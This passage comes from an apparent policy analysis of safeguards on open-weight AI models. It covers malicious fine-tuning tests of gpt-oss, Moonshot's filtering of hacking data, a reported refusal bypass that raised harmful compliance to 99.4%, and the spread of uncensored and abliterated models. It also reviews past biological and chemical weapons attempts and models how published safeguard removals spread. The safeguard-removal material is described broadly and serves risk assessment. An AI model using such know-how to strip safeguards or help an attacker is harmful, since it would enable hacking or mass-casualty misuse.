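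The team did not give the other open-weight models the same malicious training as gpt-oss, which probably made gpt-oss look less safe by comparison than it was. Other weaknesses in the tests made it look safer. The training sets were fairly small, the tools were simple, and the team did not try retraining the model on the dangerous documents that OpenAI had filtered out. The filtering seems to have had little effect. OpenAI had roughly halved the amount of text in several biology datasets, yet gpt-oss did about as well on biology as o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability whose training data was not cut this way.

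Özcan and colleagues object that OpenAI judged the model against "a moving target", using internal standards and no outside oversight. Within weeks, they add, DeepSeek and Alibaba released open-weight models of similar ability without comparable tests. Wallace and colleagues recognized part of this problem, warning that a series of small steps could carry open-weight models past the High threshold. OpenAI's absolute test guards against this only in OpenAI's own releases.

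OpenAI applied the withholding policy to gpt-oss and released the model because it judged that a strong attacker could not make it dangerous enough to withhold. The decision did not depend on any tamper-resistant safeguard. Wallace and colleagues expected that even small open-weight models might eventually fail such a test. Developers would then need better safeguards, and other defences against biological and cyber attacks, to keep releasing weights.

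### Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro

In October 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI tried to make its model Kimi K3.1 Pro less dangerous before releasing it. The model has about three trillion parameters, and Moonshot built it by giving its earlier Kimi K3 much more training. In July, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) had rated K3 significantly less capable at hacking than the newest closed models.

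The model's hacking ability rose steadily during the extra training. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) reports that Moonshot traced the rise to security material in its general training data and to security exercises in reinforcement learning, where a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. Maier concludes that nobody deliberately trained the model to hack, but the security exercises cast doubt on that conclusion. For the open-weight version, Moonshot removed security-related data from both stages and kept general programming tasks.

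It then measured the difference on an in-house test. Each task involved a recently disclosed flaw in real software, such as the core of the Linux operating system. The model received the program, its source code and a short hint, and had three attempts to build a working exploit. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) gives scores for two other open-weight models on the same test.

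| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, open-weight version | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, without the data removal | 90.5% |

The extra training would have added 57.2 percentage points to K3's score, and removing the data reduced that gain by 9.5 points, or about a sixth. Moonshot's result suggests that GLM-5.3 would have gained much of its hacking ability from general training even if Z.ai had left out the hacking practice, although the two companies trained their models differently.

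An attacker might recover the lost 9.5 points by making more attempts. If all tasks were equally hard and each attempt were independent, the open-weight version would succeed 42.5% of the time on a single attempt, and it would need between four and five attempts to match the unfiltered version's success rate over three. Real tasks vary in difficulty, so some of the gap would remain, but a skilled group would hardly notice it.

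The removal looks more useful when judged by Moonshot's stated aim. AsiaOne reports that the company told reporters it did not want to release open weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". On Moonshot's test, K3.1 Pro scored 4.7 points below DeepSeek's model, but would have scored 4.8 points above it without the removal. If the aim is to avoid exceeding the cyber capability of existing open-weight models, a cut of under ten points was enough on this test, at least in comparison with DeepSeek's model.

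Moonshot used a different ceiling in its own justification. According to Maier, it compared K3.1 Pro with closed models that had been public for at least three months and said K3.1 Pro was still behind them. This would be a lax general rule. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, puts the best open-weight model, GLM-5.3, six to seven months behind the best closed ones, so developers could cut that gap by about half and still satisfy a three-month rule. Closed models are also a poor measure of what attackers already have, because the companies that host them can monitor users and block requests.

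Moonshot AI promised in its *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* to release the full weights by 4 November. Five days after that date, the research organisation FAR.AI published an outside test of the model's refusals, *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards* (Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine, 2026). The model gave harmful help in response to only 0.3% of direct requests, but a simple bypass raised the figure to as much as 99.4%. A casual user could therefore get at whatever hacking ability the data removal had left in the model.

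No outside group appears to have published a test of how well the released weights build exploits, so the 81.0% figure is still Moonshot's own. No one seems to have measured how much fine-tuning on hacking data would restore the missing points, either. A developer would need to know this before relying on data removal to stop a skilled group.

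## How skilled the groups and individuals who sought mass-casualty weapons were

Only some of the groups that have sought mass-casualty weapons fit the catastrophe-first assumption that people who could kill thousands could also defeat a weak safeguard. Most serious attempts involved somebody with scientific training, but it was often in a neighbouring field and did not necessarily bring skill with computers. The usual obstacles were materials and practical laboratory work.

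### Groups with scientists

Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult that expected an apocalypse and eventually tried to start one, ran the most extensive biological weapons programme yet discovered outside a government. In *Aum Shinrikyo* (2012), Danzig, Sageman and colleagues reconstructed the programme with help from former insiders. By 1995 the cult had about 10,000 members in Japan, and it was willing to spend millions of dollars on unconventional weapons. The head of its biological work, Seiichi Endo, had studied veterinary medicine and then virology. He had little practice growing bacteria, the source of both weapons he pursued, botulinum toxin and anthrax.

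Between 1990 and 1993 Aum Shinrikyo brewed an estimated 450 tonnes of what it hoped was botulinum toxin, then 10 to 20 tonnes of anthrax slurry. It sprayed them around Tokyo and near two American naval bases. Nobody appears to have fallen ill, including a member who fell into a fermenting tank. In *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo*, Bleek says the most likely reason is that the cult never had a dangerous strain of either bacterium. Bleek, who worked on the early stages of the Danzig study, thinks Aum would probably have failed even with the right strains, because it would have struggled to grow them, avoid infecting its own members and spread what it produced.

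The same cult did much better with chemistry. Its chief chemist had a master's degree in organic chemistry, and its two attacks with the nerve agent sarin, in 1994 and 1995, killed 20 people, according to CNAS's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011). Japan's Ministry of Justice puts the toll of the second attack, on the Tokyo subway, at 13 dead and more than 5,800 injured. Danzig's explanation was that growing bacteria takes "a hands-on feel", whereas a trained chemist can follow a recipe. Senior members also held Aum back by exaggerating their progress to please the cult's leader, and fear of the police led the cult to shelve its weapons work several times.

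Al-Qaeda's anthrax programme, which began in 1999, was tiny by comparison. Its budget was $2,000 to $4,000, according to the Combating Terrorism Center's *Revisiting al-Qa`ida's Anthrax Program*. The first scientist, Abdur Rauf Ahmed, was a microbiologist at a Pakistani research council. He complained about a lack of money and reported that he could not get a dangerous strain. Al-Qaeda dropped him in 2000. His successor, Yazid Sufaat, was a former Malaysian army medical officer with a bachelor's degree. The invasion of Afghanistan in October 2001 forced the group to abandon its laboratory.

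Experts disagree about how far Sufaat got. Rolf Mowatt-Larssen, a former CIA officer, believes that al-Qaeda had obtained deadly anthrax by September 2001 but had not turned it into a weapon, according to the Deccan Herald. The journalist Peter Bergen called the programme "a big dud", but the Washington Examiner's *Al Qaeda's Anthrax Program Was A Threat Too* disputes this. If Mowatt-Larssen is right, al-Qaeda got further with a few thousand dollars than Aum did with millions, and an army stopped it before its scientists' skill was properly tested.

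Unlike the other two, Islamic State controlled a city. After it captured Mosul in 2014, it recruited a geologist from an Iraqi ministry and put him to work with other scientists, according to Kurdistan 24's *ISIS used chemical weapons against Peshmerga, others* (2019). The programme followed nearly two decades of experiments by jihadist groups. It made Islamic State the first non-state group to both produce a banned chemical agent and fire it in projectiles, according to Combating Terrorism Center's *The Evolution of the Islamic State's Chemical Weapons Efforts*.

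Islamic State's chemical weapons had modest results. The head of the international chemical weapons watchdog described the group's mustard agent as "poor quality but still harmful", Ahram Online reported. One artillery attack on the Syrian town of Marea left 11 people with symptoms, according to the Arms Control Association's *Islamic State Group Blamed for Chemical Attack in Syria*. WaterISAC's *How the Islamic State Developed Chemical Weapons* (2019) puts the total at hundreds of casualties, among soldiers and civilians. Ordinary weapons killed far more people in the same war. The group may not have cared much about the programme. *Islamic State Chemical Weapons* (Binder, Quigley and Tinsley, 2018) found that the group's propaganda hardly mentioned chemical attacks, and doubted that the case predicts much about later terrorism.

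### Small groups and individuals

The biological attack that made the most people ill needed less skill than any of these programmes. In 1984 followers of the guru Rajneesh, who lived on a commune in Oregon, contaminated salad bars with salmonella to keep local people from voting in a county election. About a dozen people took part, and one of the two main planners was a nurse. No more than four people worked on the bacteria, which the commune's medical company had bought from a supplier. The attack made 751 people ill and put 45 of them in hospital, according to George Washington University, and nobody died. The harm was limited largely because the group wanted to make voters ill and chose an agent that seldom kills.

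The anthrax letters of 2001 killed five people and infected 17 others in the United States. The FBI concluded that the sender was Bruce Ivins, a microbiologist who had worked on anthrax vaccines at an Army laboratory for about two decades. Ivins killed himself in 2008 before prosecutors could charge him, and a National Academy of Sciences panel later found that the scientific evidence alone could not prove where the anthrax came from. If the FBI was right, the deadliest biological attack by a non-state actor in recent decades was carried out by an insider who needed no recruits, no money of his own and no help finding a strain. Few people died partly because the sender mailed the anthrax, in letters that sometimes warned the recipient.

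Lone extremists without such a job have achieved very little with mass-casualty weapons. *Mapping Far-right Chemical, Biological, Radiological, and Nuclear (CBRN) Terrorism Efforts* (Koehler and Popella, 2020) surveyed far-right cases in Western countries because most research had concentrated on religious groups. Ian Davison, a British lorry driver and white supremacist, went to prison in 2010 for making the poison ricin at home, but hurt nobody with it. Anders Breivik, who murdered 77 people in Norway in 2011, recommended anthrax in his manifesto, but Bleek notes that no evidence has emerged that he had any. He was patient and well organised, and he used a bomb and guns, which suggests that someone intent on killing has easier options than biological weapons.

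### How often anyone tries

Two serious attempts are too few to estimate a reliable rate. Bleek counted only two non-state efforts to make and spread anthrax or an airborne biological weapon, Aum's and the 2001 letters. *Aum Shinrikyo's Biological Weapons Program* counts only Aum as having tried to kill on a large scale with biological agents. In 2001, Carus wrote in *Bioterrorism and Biocrimes* that some policymakers thought a mass-casualty attack was only a matter of time, while other analysts drew much calmer conclusions from the record. Twenty-five years later, the record still supports a wide range of views.

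A simple calculation shows how wide. No known attacker outside a government has killed even a hundred people with a biological weapon. If the chance of such an attack were a constant *p* each year, the chance of seeing none in the 36 years from 1990 to 2025 would be

(1 − *p*)^36

This drops below 5% once *p* exceeds about 8%. The record is therefore strong evidence against a yearly chance above 8%, but it can't be used to tell one in 100 from one in 10,000. Above one in 10,000, the expected yearly loss from a $10 trillion pandemic exceeds $1 billion a year of ordinary misuse. Nearly all of those years also came before AI models could give useful advice on laboratory work.

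Failed attempts are easy to miss. The authorities did not notice Aum's botulinum releases in 1990. Police collected samples of its anthrax slurry in 1993, after neighbours complained about the smell, but nobody tested them until after the subway attack. In Oregon, health officials thought a deliberate attack unlikely, and the FBI uncovered it only while investigating the commune for other crimes, as CHDS's *Rajneeshee Bioterror Attack* recounts. If many failures go undetected, more people have tried than the catalogues list, and a smaller share of them succeeded.

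An early arrest ends a plot before anyone learns whether it would have worked, and governments may keep such cases secret. Databases can also include hoaxes and people who did little more than own a poison, which inflates their counts. These problems have little effect on the count of mass killings, because an attack that killed hundreds would be hard to overlook, though investigators could mistake a deliberate epidemic for a natural one.

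### What the attackers lacked

Making a mass-casualty weapon takes book knowledge, hands-on skill, materials and an organisation that can keep going. Which of these was missing varied a good deal from case to case.

| Case | Book knowledge | Hands-on skill | Materials | Organisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aum, biological | Some, mostly in another field | Weak | Probably no dangerous strain | Large and rich, but erratic |
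| Aum, chemical | Good | Adequate | Available commercially | The same |
| Al-Qaeda, anthrax | Good at first, then basic | Hardly tested | Disputed | Tiny budget, ended by invasion |
| Islamic State, chemical | Adequate | Enough for a poor product | Available in captured territory | Strong until it lost Mosul |
| Rajneeshees | Enough for a mild agent | Adequate | Bought from a supplier | Small and secretive |
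| Ivins, on the FBI's account | Expert | Expert | At his workplace | One man |
| Most lone extremists | Slight | Slight | Small amounts at most | One person |

These groups and individuals were seldom held back mainly by a lack of book knowledge, which is the most obvious thing a language model provides. Ayman al-Zawahiri, the al-Qaeda leader who started the anthrax programme, was a surgeon and had already read widely on the subject. He wrote to a colleague in 1999 that "looking for a specialist is the fastest, safest, and cheapest way". He wanted someone who could apply the books to the group's own circumstances and find out what had gone wrong when an experiment failed. Unlike a book, a good model can do some of this.

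Models can help less with materials, because a supplier or a laboratory still has to provide them. Models might help an organisation plan its work, but Aum sprayed its botulinum preparation even though mice exposed to it had shown no effects. Its leaders already had evidence that the weapon was harmless, and they might have ignored better advice too.

It is unclear how much a tampered model could help a novice learn hands-on laboratory skills. If people can learn these skills only from a teacher, the model will give the novice little more than confidence. But if people can learn them from text and pictures, the lack of these skills, an important barrier in past cases, is easier to overcome than those cases suggest.

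### Novices with and without a model

Early controlled studies tested written plans rather than laboratory work. Mouton, Lucas and Guest of the RAND Corporation reported in 2024 that teams with a 2023 language model wrote attack plans no more workable than those of teams with only the internet. The same year, OpenAI gave GPT-4 to half of a group of 100 biologists and students. Their answers were slightly better than the other half's, though the difference could have been chance. In 2025 Anthropic reported a larger effect in a small trial of a newer model, Claude Opus 4. People who used it to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon scored about two and a half times as high as people without it.

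A good plan may still fail in the laboratory. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest test of this, a trial by the research organisation Active Site. It ran from June to August 2025 with 153 people, mostly undergraduates, none of whom had more than two weeks' experience with the relevant techniques. They worked alone in a fully equipped laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions. The organisers gave them safety training and a goal for each task, but no instructions for reaching it.

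Seventy-seven randomly chosen participants had access to the internet and the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, while the other 76 had only the internet. The models ran without the separate safety filters that companies usually apply, so the trial came fairly close to testing an unprotected model.

The five tasks used a harmless virus and together resembled the work of building a virus from its genetic sequence. The main measure was how many people completed all three central tasks: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 people with access to AI models did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%).

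So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. It had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Forecasters had expected 27% of model users and 12% of the others to finish.

Model users did better on partial measures of success. In the cell-growing task, 69% of them succeeded, against 55% of the others, a difference that narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. They also succeeded about six days sooner. Model users had a higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 steps that the team tracked across the four tasks after the first. Hong and colleagues pooled the data and estimated that a model makes success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. They ran this analysis after seeing the main results, so it is weaker evidence than the planned comparison.

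Models did worst where participants needed exact answers. In the DNA task, the models often gave wrong sequences and recommended the wrong supplies, and novices could not tell that these were wrong. Participants in both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single model, probably because videos show how to do the physical steps.

More than half of the beginners in the internet-only group learned to keep human cells alive without a teacher, although the organisers had expected this to be difficult. Aum's long failure with bacteria had made such skills look much harder to acquire. But the trial's participants had a good laboratory with the right supplies among its stock, and quick, reliable checks on their work. They did not have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory or combine the separate tasks into one project.

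### From one step to a whole weapon

Small gains at several stages could combine into a larger one. Suppose a group must obtain a strain, grow it, process it and spread it, with a 10% chance of success at each stage. Its chance of completing all four is one in 10,000. If a model makes each of the last three stages 1.4 times as likely to succeed and doesn't affect the first, the overall chance rises to about one in 3,600, or 2.7 times as high.

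The trial gives some reason to doubt this multiplication. The pooled analysis of its three central tasks estimated an improvement of only 1.3 times, with a wide margin of error. One reason may be that the stages are not independent. The few people who can do the hardest stage can usually do the easier ones already, so help with the easier stages adds little.

The participants were also not much like Endo, Sufaat or Islamic State's geologist, who all had some scientific training. Such people could recognise some of a model's mistakes and would know what to ask next. Hong and colleagues suggest that trained users get more out of models for this reason. If so, a trial of complete novices understates the uplift for the half-trained scientists who have tended to run such programmes.

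The trial also understates what current models could do. Participants mainly used models such as Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and OpenAI's o3, and GPT-5 was available only for the last two weeks. OpenAI's maliciously trained gpt-oss averaged about the same as o3 on SecureBio's biology tests, so the trial is a reasonable guide to what a beginner could have done with the best tampered open-weight models of that summer, but a poor guide to those of late 2026. Hong and colleagues mention a newer specialised system, Biomni Lab, that makes significantly fewer errors in analysing sequences, one of the tasks the trial's models handled poorly. A repeat of the trial would probably find more uplift in choosing DNA and supplies, but perhaps not much more in handling cells.

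### Attackers who have used AI

Actual attackers have so far used AI for more familiar purposes, such as researching explosives. Police said that the soldier who blew up a Tesla Cybertruck outside a Las Vegas hotel in January 2025 had asked ChatGPT about explosives. According to federal prosecutors, the man who bombed a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California, that May had researched explosives with an AI chat program. In both attacks, only the attacker died. Neither man needed to modify a model, and both were looking for information that had been available long before chatbots.

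The 2026 cases that involved more technical skill were in hacking, such as the ransomware affiliates' break-ins with AI agents. Both the bombers and the hackers used AI for kinds of attack that people were already carrying out without it. Their cases are therefore weak evidence about biology, where the worry is that a model would enable someone to carry out a kind of attack they otherwise couldn't.

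### Whether they could have tampered with a model

Aum's own staff could have removed a safeguard. Its spokesman, Fumihiro Joyu, had a master's degree in artificial intelligence, and the cult ran a computer business. A safeguard that costs a few hundred dollars to remove would hardly have slowed it down. Aum belongs in the skilled-group tier, as does Islamic State, which ranks near the top because it held territory and could put a city's professionals to work. Islamic State found a geologist for its chemical programme and could presumably have found a programmer as well.

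Al-Qaeda's anthrax programme is harder to classify, but its staff and budget put it closer to a hobbyist modifier than to a skilled group, even though al-Qaeda was planning the attacks of 11 September 2001. The programme could have afforded the published attack on a filtered model, which needs $200 of computing, or 5% to 10% of its budget. But neither of its scientists is known to have had the skill to carry it out, so al-Qaeda would have had to recruit someone else or, today, use an AI agent.

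Most of the individuals would have been casual users of AI models. Nothing in the public record suggests that Ivins, Davison or the nurse on the Oregon commune could have fine-tuned one. Ivins was among the most experienced anthrax researchers in the country but would have ranked near the bottom in skill at tampering with models. He also did not need a model, so no safeguard would have made a difference to him. Davison lacked so much of what a weapon requires that a model's advice would probably not have made him capable of mass murder.

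The premise that dangerous people can defeat weak safeguards is therefore true of groups like Aum and Islamic State but not of most individuals acting alone. A safeguard would matter most against someone whose skill falls between Davison's and Ivins's, who has enough training to use a model's advice but still needs it. Sufaat fits that description, as does the microbiology graduate in Zhang's taxonomy. Even a safeguard that any competent programmer could remove could stop such people if they worked without help. They could get past it by recruiting a programmer, having an AI agent remove it, or downloading a model that someone else had already modified.

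## What changes when one attacker can share the result with everyone

A half-trained scientist like Sufaat would probably get past a safeguard today by downloading a model that someone else has modified. He wouldn't have to trust a programmer he had recruited, or pay for an AI agent that might refuse the job. A fraudster or a teenager could use the same copy.

Suppose a safeguard costs *c* to remove, and attacker *i* can muster at most *k*ᵢ, counting skill as well as money. An attacker who works alone gets past it only if

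*k*ᵢ ≥ *c*

Now let *K* be the largest *k* among people who are willing to publish a modified model. Once that person has published one, attacker *i* gets past the safeguard if

max(*k*ᵢ, *K*) ≥ *c*

Once an attacker publishes a model with its safeguard removed, casual users can use it without knowing how to remove the safeguard themselves. By this argument, a safeguard has to stop the most capable attacker willing to publish. If that attacker can spend $1,000, raising the cost of removal from $5 to $200 gives no lasting protection against anyone.

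The conclusion follows only if people who could not have made the published copy can find it and run it, and if it works for them. The developer must also be unable to fix the safeguard afterwards, and no developer can fix copies that people have already downloaded.

### From DVDs to door locks

The argument comes from copy protection. In 2002 four Microsoft engineers, Biddle, England and colleagues, in *The Darknet and the Future of Content Distribution*, asked whether any technical measure could stop people from sharing films and music. By "darknet" they meant every means of sharing digital content, from discs passed between friends to file-sharing networks. They made three assumptions:

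1. Some users can get any widely distributed item in a form that they can copy.
2. Users copy things when they can and when the things interest them.
3. Fast connections link the users.

If attackers can share a model after removing its safeguards, protection fails for everyone once a few attackers succeed. Those few may well be experts, but everyone else can copy the unprotected file without any expertise.

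Biddle and colleagues also considered what happens when the method of cracking a player leaks as well as the film. They called a system weak in the "break-once, break everywhere" sense if what someone learns by cracking one player lets others crack theirs. Their example was DVDs. The program that unlocked them spread through websites, newsgroups and even T-shirts, although developing such a program was in principle a crime under American law.

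*Class Breaks* (Schneier, 2016) describes the same pattern in computer security. A burglar who picks mechanical locks needs skill and time for each door. Someone who finds a flaw in an electronic hotel lock can write software that opens every door of that design, then give it to people with no skill at all. Schneier compares this to the difference between burglaries, which happen to one house at a time, and floods, which happen to the whole neighbourhood or to nobody. Adding up expected harm tier by tier assumes that each attacker succeeds or fails independently, as burglars do.

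The comparison with copy protection works best for refusal training, because the dangerous ability is already in the weights, much as the film is already on the disc. The weights and the film are both files that anyone can copy perfectly. Open-weight developers are worse off than film studios in one respect, because some copy-protection vendors could update their systems after a crack.

Pretraining data filtering fits the comparison less well. A filtered model contains no hidden virology knowledge to release, so an attacker has to add it. But once someone has done this, the modified model is as easy to copy as any other file.

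### How fast published breaks arrive

How long a safeguard protects casual users depends on how many people try to remove it, how often they succeed and how often they share. A simple model multiplies these numbers for each tier and adds the results:

*λ* = Σ *aᵢ* · *sᵢ* · *wᵢ*

Here *aᵢ* is the number of attempts a year by tier *i*, *sᵢ* is the chance that an attempt succeeds, and *wᵢ* is the chance that a successful attacker shares the result. The sum, *λ*, is the expected number of published breaks a year. If they arrive independently and at a constant rate, the chance of at least one within *t* years is

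1 − exp(−*λt*)

*Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) applies the same mathematics to the time an attacker needs to find a substitute for a model that its developer withholds. It adds the rates for separate routes, such as theft and foreign releases, just as this sum adds the rates for separate tiers.

The numbers below are invented, to illustrate how the formula behaves.

| Who tries | Attempts a year | Chance of success | Chance of sharing | Published breaks a year |
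|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hobbyist modifiers | 1,000 | 0.002 | 0.5 | 1 |
| State programmes | 3 | 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.027 |
| Hobbyist modifiers, against a stronger safeguard | 1,000 | 0.0002 | 0.5 | 0.1 |

Each hobbyist has only a 1 in 500 chance, but together they produce an average of one published break a year. The chance of at least one within a year is 63%. State programmes nearly always succeed but rarely share their results, so including them raises the figure only to 64%.

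If the developer then makes success ten times rarer for hobbyists and changes nothing for states, the combined rate falls to 0.127. The chance of a published break within a year falls to about 12%, and the median wait rises from eight months to five and a half years. Safeguards may therefore need to resist the attackers who publish, even though casual users are more numerous and states are more dangerous.

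A few experts who share freely could undo most of this improvement. If skilled testers made ten attempts a year, succeeded one time in five and published half their successes, they would add an average of one published break a year, and the chance of a break within a year would return to 68%. Academic researchers fit this description best, since publishing is part of their job.

The example also shows that the rule about the ablest publisher is a little too simple, because numbers can make up for ability. A thousand hobbyists with poor odds contribute as much to the rate as ten experts with good odds. Developers also have little information for estimating how likely an attacker is to share the result. None of the six attributes in Zhang's taxonomy covers this, so two attackers with the same profile could differ fiftyfold in how likely they are to publish.

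The model's weakest assumption is probably that the rate of published breaks is constant. At a constant rate, the stronger safeguard would have a 32% chance of a published break within three years. If the rate grew by a factor of 1.4 a year, in step with the computing a dollar buys, the chance would be 48%. Breaks are also not independent, because one published tool can help thousands of later attempts succeed.

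### What sharing does to the two views

On the floor-raising view, the main benefit of a safeguard is that it stops casual users. In the invented extortion case, a modest safeguard saved $12.2 million a year, almost all of it this way. Suppose that casual users switch to a modified copy as soon as one appears, and that the safeguard saves nothing after that. If it would save *V* a year while unbroken, the expected saving over *t* years is

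*V* · (1 − exp(−*λt*)) / *λ*

At the original rate of 1.027, the safeguard saves $11.3 million over three years, instead of the $36.6 million it would save if nobody published a break. The stronger safeguard saves $30.4 million. Almost all of the extra $19 million comes from keeping casual users out longer. A developer who worries only about casual users therefore has good reason to design against hobbyists, as the history of image generators also suggested.

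Commey's results could change a lot if attackers share what they produce. He argues that removable safeguards can be worth having because they deter opportunistic attackers, even though sophisticated ones will strip them. In his baseline, which also uses illustrative numbers, safeguards prevent 62% of opportunistic misuse, and an open release with them scores 0.84 units of welfare higher than one with minimal restrictions. But in his model sophisticated attackers never pass anything on to opportunistic ones, so the 62% never falls.

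It is easy to add sharing to this calculation. Commey discounts future harm at a rate *ρ* of 0.35 a year, so preventing a constant amount of harm *D* each year is worth *D*/*ρ*. If a published break ends the protection at rate *λ*, it is worth only

*D* / (*ρ* + *λ*)

With *λ* at 1, about a quarter of the value is left. The safeguard's advantage falls from 0.84 to 0.03 if it continues to burden legitimate users after the break, or to about 0.32 if they also switch to the modified copy. The advantage stays positive in both cases in this example, but a slightly greater burden on legitimate users would make the first figure negative.

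How sharing affects the catastrophe-first view depends on whether a dangerous group could remove the safeguard itself. Aum and Islamic State probably could have, so a published copy without the safeguard would only have saved them some effort. Al-Qaeda's anthrax team probably could not have, and a copy published by a stranger would have removed that obstacle.

Weapons programmes also last long enough for a group to wait for someone else to publish a break. Al-Qaeda's ran for about two years. The chance that a safeguard goes that long without a published break is 13% at a rate of 1.027 breaks a year, and 78% at a rate of 0.127. A developer who wants to keep a model from such a team must therefore design safeguards to resist hobbyists who would not want to help the team, as well as the team itself.

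### Models, tools and services

People who remove refusals do share the results. The most detailed survey, 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), found 3,471 original models on Hugging Face, published between January 2024 and early March 2026, whose makers had deliberately removed safety behaviour. *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that in July 2026 the site had more than 6,500 models with tags that indicate missing safeguards.

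Lin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, used a different method and counted 11,598 uncensored models with an average of 15,461 downloads each, or about 179 million in total. The total is not a count of users, since one person or automated system can download a model many times. A few very popular models also pull up the average, including one with 2.6 million downloads.

Making a modified model and making it easy to run are mostly separate jobs. 10a Labs found at least 1,055 accounts that published modified models and at least 1,011 that compressed them to run on ordinary computers. Only 24% of the first group did both. Three accounts produced 52% of the 8,164 compressed copies, and the largest used a partly automated system that took requests from the public. A maker can therefore upload a model once and leave strangers to compress it and share the copies.

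Original models had an average of 2.4 compressed copies each, but one prolific maker's 192 models had about 1,800 copies, or nine each, compared with about two each for everyone else's. Popular models are therefore much harder to get rid of than the average model.

These counts have weaknesses. 10a Labs used an AI model to classify the entries, and nobody checked a sample by hand. The figures also count pages on the hub, and several pages may contain the same weights. More importantly for the rate model, no survey can count the people who remove a safeguard and keep the result to themselves, so the chance of sharing remains unknown.

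Sharing a method can do more damage than sharing a model, because other people can apply the method to later releases. Until November 2025, removing a model's refusals required some knowledge of how the model works internally. Then a developer published a free tool that automated the job. Makers produced about 89 original models with refusals removed a month before the tool came out, and about 338 a month over the next four and a half months. The number of makers rose from roughly 640 to more than 1,055.

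The tool probably does not explain the whole increase. Makers visibly used it for 54% of new originals in early 2026. The remaining originals, about 155 a month, are still well above the earlier 89, though some of their makers may have used the tool without saying so. More new base models and more interest in them could explain the rest.

People can share training data too. 10a Labs found 178 datasets that it classified as malicious, though it does not report how many concerned weapons. Sharing data matters most for filtered models, because once one specialist has assembled and published good training material, others pay only for computing. If the first attack cost $50,000, the next might cost $200.

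Some companies sell access to a modified model. *While AI Industry Frets Over Safeguards, One Company Is Building a Model* (Wright, 2026) describes a startup in Palo Alto whose website advertises AI that "doesn't say no" and whose latest product is GLM-5.3 without many of the usual safeguards. The startup launched a cheaper version in October (Wright, *Abliteration Launches Cheaper Version of Its ‘Unrestricted AI‘*, 2026). Another company, Venice.ai, commissioned a well-known maker of modified models to produce a version of a Mistral model, which volunteers then repackaged 73 times. Venice charges $0.20 per million tokens that a user sends to one of its uncensored models.

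A customer of such a service needs neither skill nor hardware. But he has to send his requests to a company, which could keep records and must answer to the authorities where it operates, so a cautious terrorist would probably prefer to run his own copy of the model.

| What someone shares | What a casual user still needs | Use against later models |
|---|---|---|
| Modified model | A computer able to run it | None |
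| Tool that removes safeguards | A computer and a little skill | Works until developers change the safeguard enough |
| Training data | A computer and the ability to fine-tune | Works on most models |
| Paid access | A small fee | Depends on what the company adds |

Attackers' willingness to share a modified model probably depends on what the safeguard blocks. Of the 1,643 programs built on uncensored models that 10a Labs found on the code-sharing site GitHub, 37% were general chatbots. Many people who remove refusals seem to want a chatbot that doesn't lecture them or that writes sexual fiction. But refusal training usually covers every forbidden subject at once, so the copies they publish may also answer questions about weapons.

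A filter that removes only virology separates these motives. Hardly any hobbyist has an innocent reason to put the virology back, and those who do may hesitate to upload the result. If only one successful hobbyist in 20 shared it, instead of one in two, the rate of published breaks would fall tenfold even if the safeguard were no harder to break. Nobody has measured this, so it is speculation, but it suggests that developers should keep safeguards against mass harm separate from those against swearing and erotica.

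### How soon the first copies appear

No one seems to have systematically measured how soon the first modified copy of a new model appears. In the cases known from 2026, it appeared quickly. Z.ai released the weights of GLM-5.3 in late August, and Wright reports that the Palo Alto startup launched its version on 31 August. Someone had posted a modified copy of Google's Gemma 4 12B by 5 June, within days of the original's release. According to the uploader's own figures on Hugging Face, the copy gave no real refusals to 100 harmful requests, and the way it otherwise predicts text changed very little.

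One maker in the 10a Labs survey used the automated tool on 72 families of base models in 79 days, almost one a day. The evidence for models released in 2025 is less direct. Chinese models made up 1% of new uncensored releases at the start of 2024 and 55% by the second quarter of 2025, mostly because of Alibaba's popular Qwen family. Makers evidently turn to new models as they become popular, but quarterly figures are too coarse to determine whether a particular model's safeguards were removed within a day of its release or a month.

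Judging roughly from these cases, the invented rate of one break a year looks far too low for refusal training. If the first copy takes a week on average, *λ* is about 52. Making published breaks ten times rarer would extend the average wait to only ten weeks. To reach the 12% yearly chance in the example, a developer would have to make them about 400 times rarer. Making the attack 400 times more expensive might not be enough, because no one knows how the number of successful hobbyists changes with the cost.

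There is no comparable evidence for models with stronger safeguards. A filtered model might go years without a published break, but possibly only because nobody tried very hard to teach dangerous biology to a 7-billion-parameter research model. Similarly, Biddle and colleagues observed that copy-protection systems typically lasted for months to years, but mostly on content that few people wanted and that was also available unprotected.

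Even if a published break is inevitable, a delay gives defenders time to act. A formula from Commey's analysis of early access for defenders can be adapted to this race. If defenders finish their work at rate *μ* and published breaks arrive at rate *λ*, the chance that the defenders finish first is

*μ* / (*μ* + *λ*)

In Commey's baseline, *μ* is 2.5 a year, so defenders take about five months on average. They would win 5% of the time against a rate of 52, 71% against a rate of 1, and 95% against a rate of 0.127. The calculation makes most sense for hacking, where defenders can finish repairing a known set of flaws.

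### When a shared copy is hard to use

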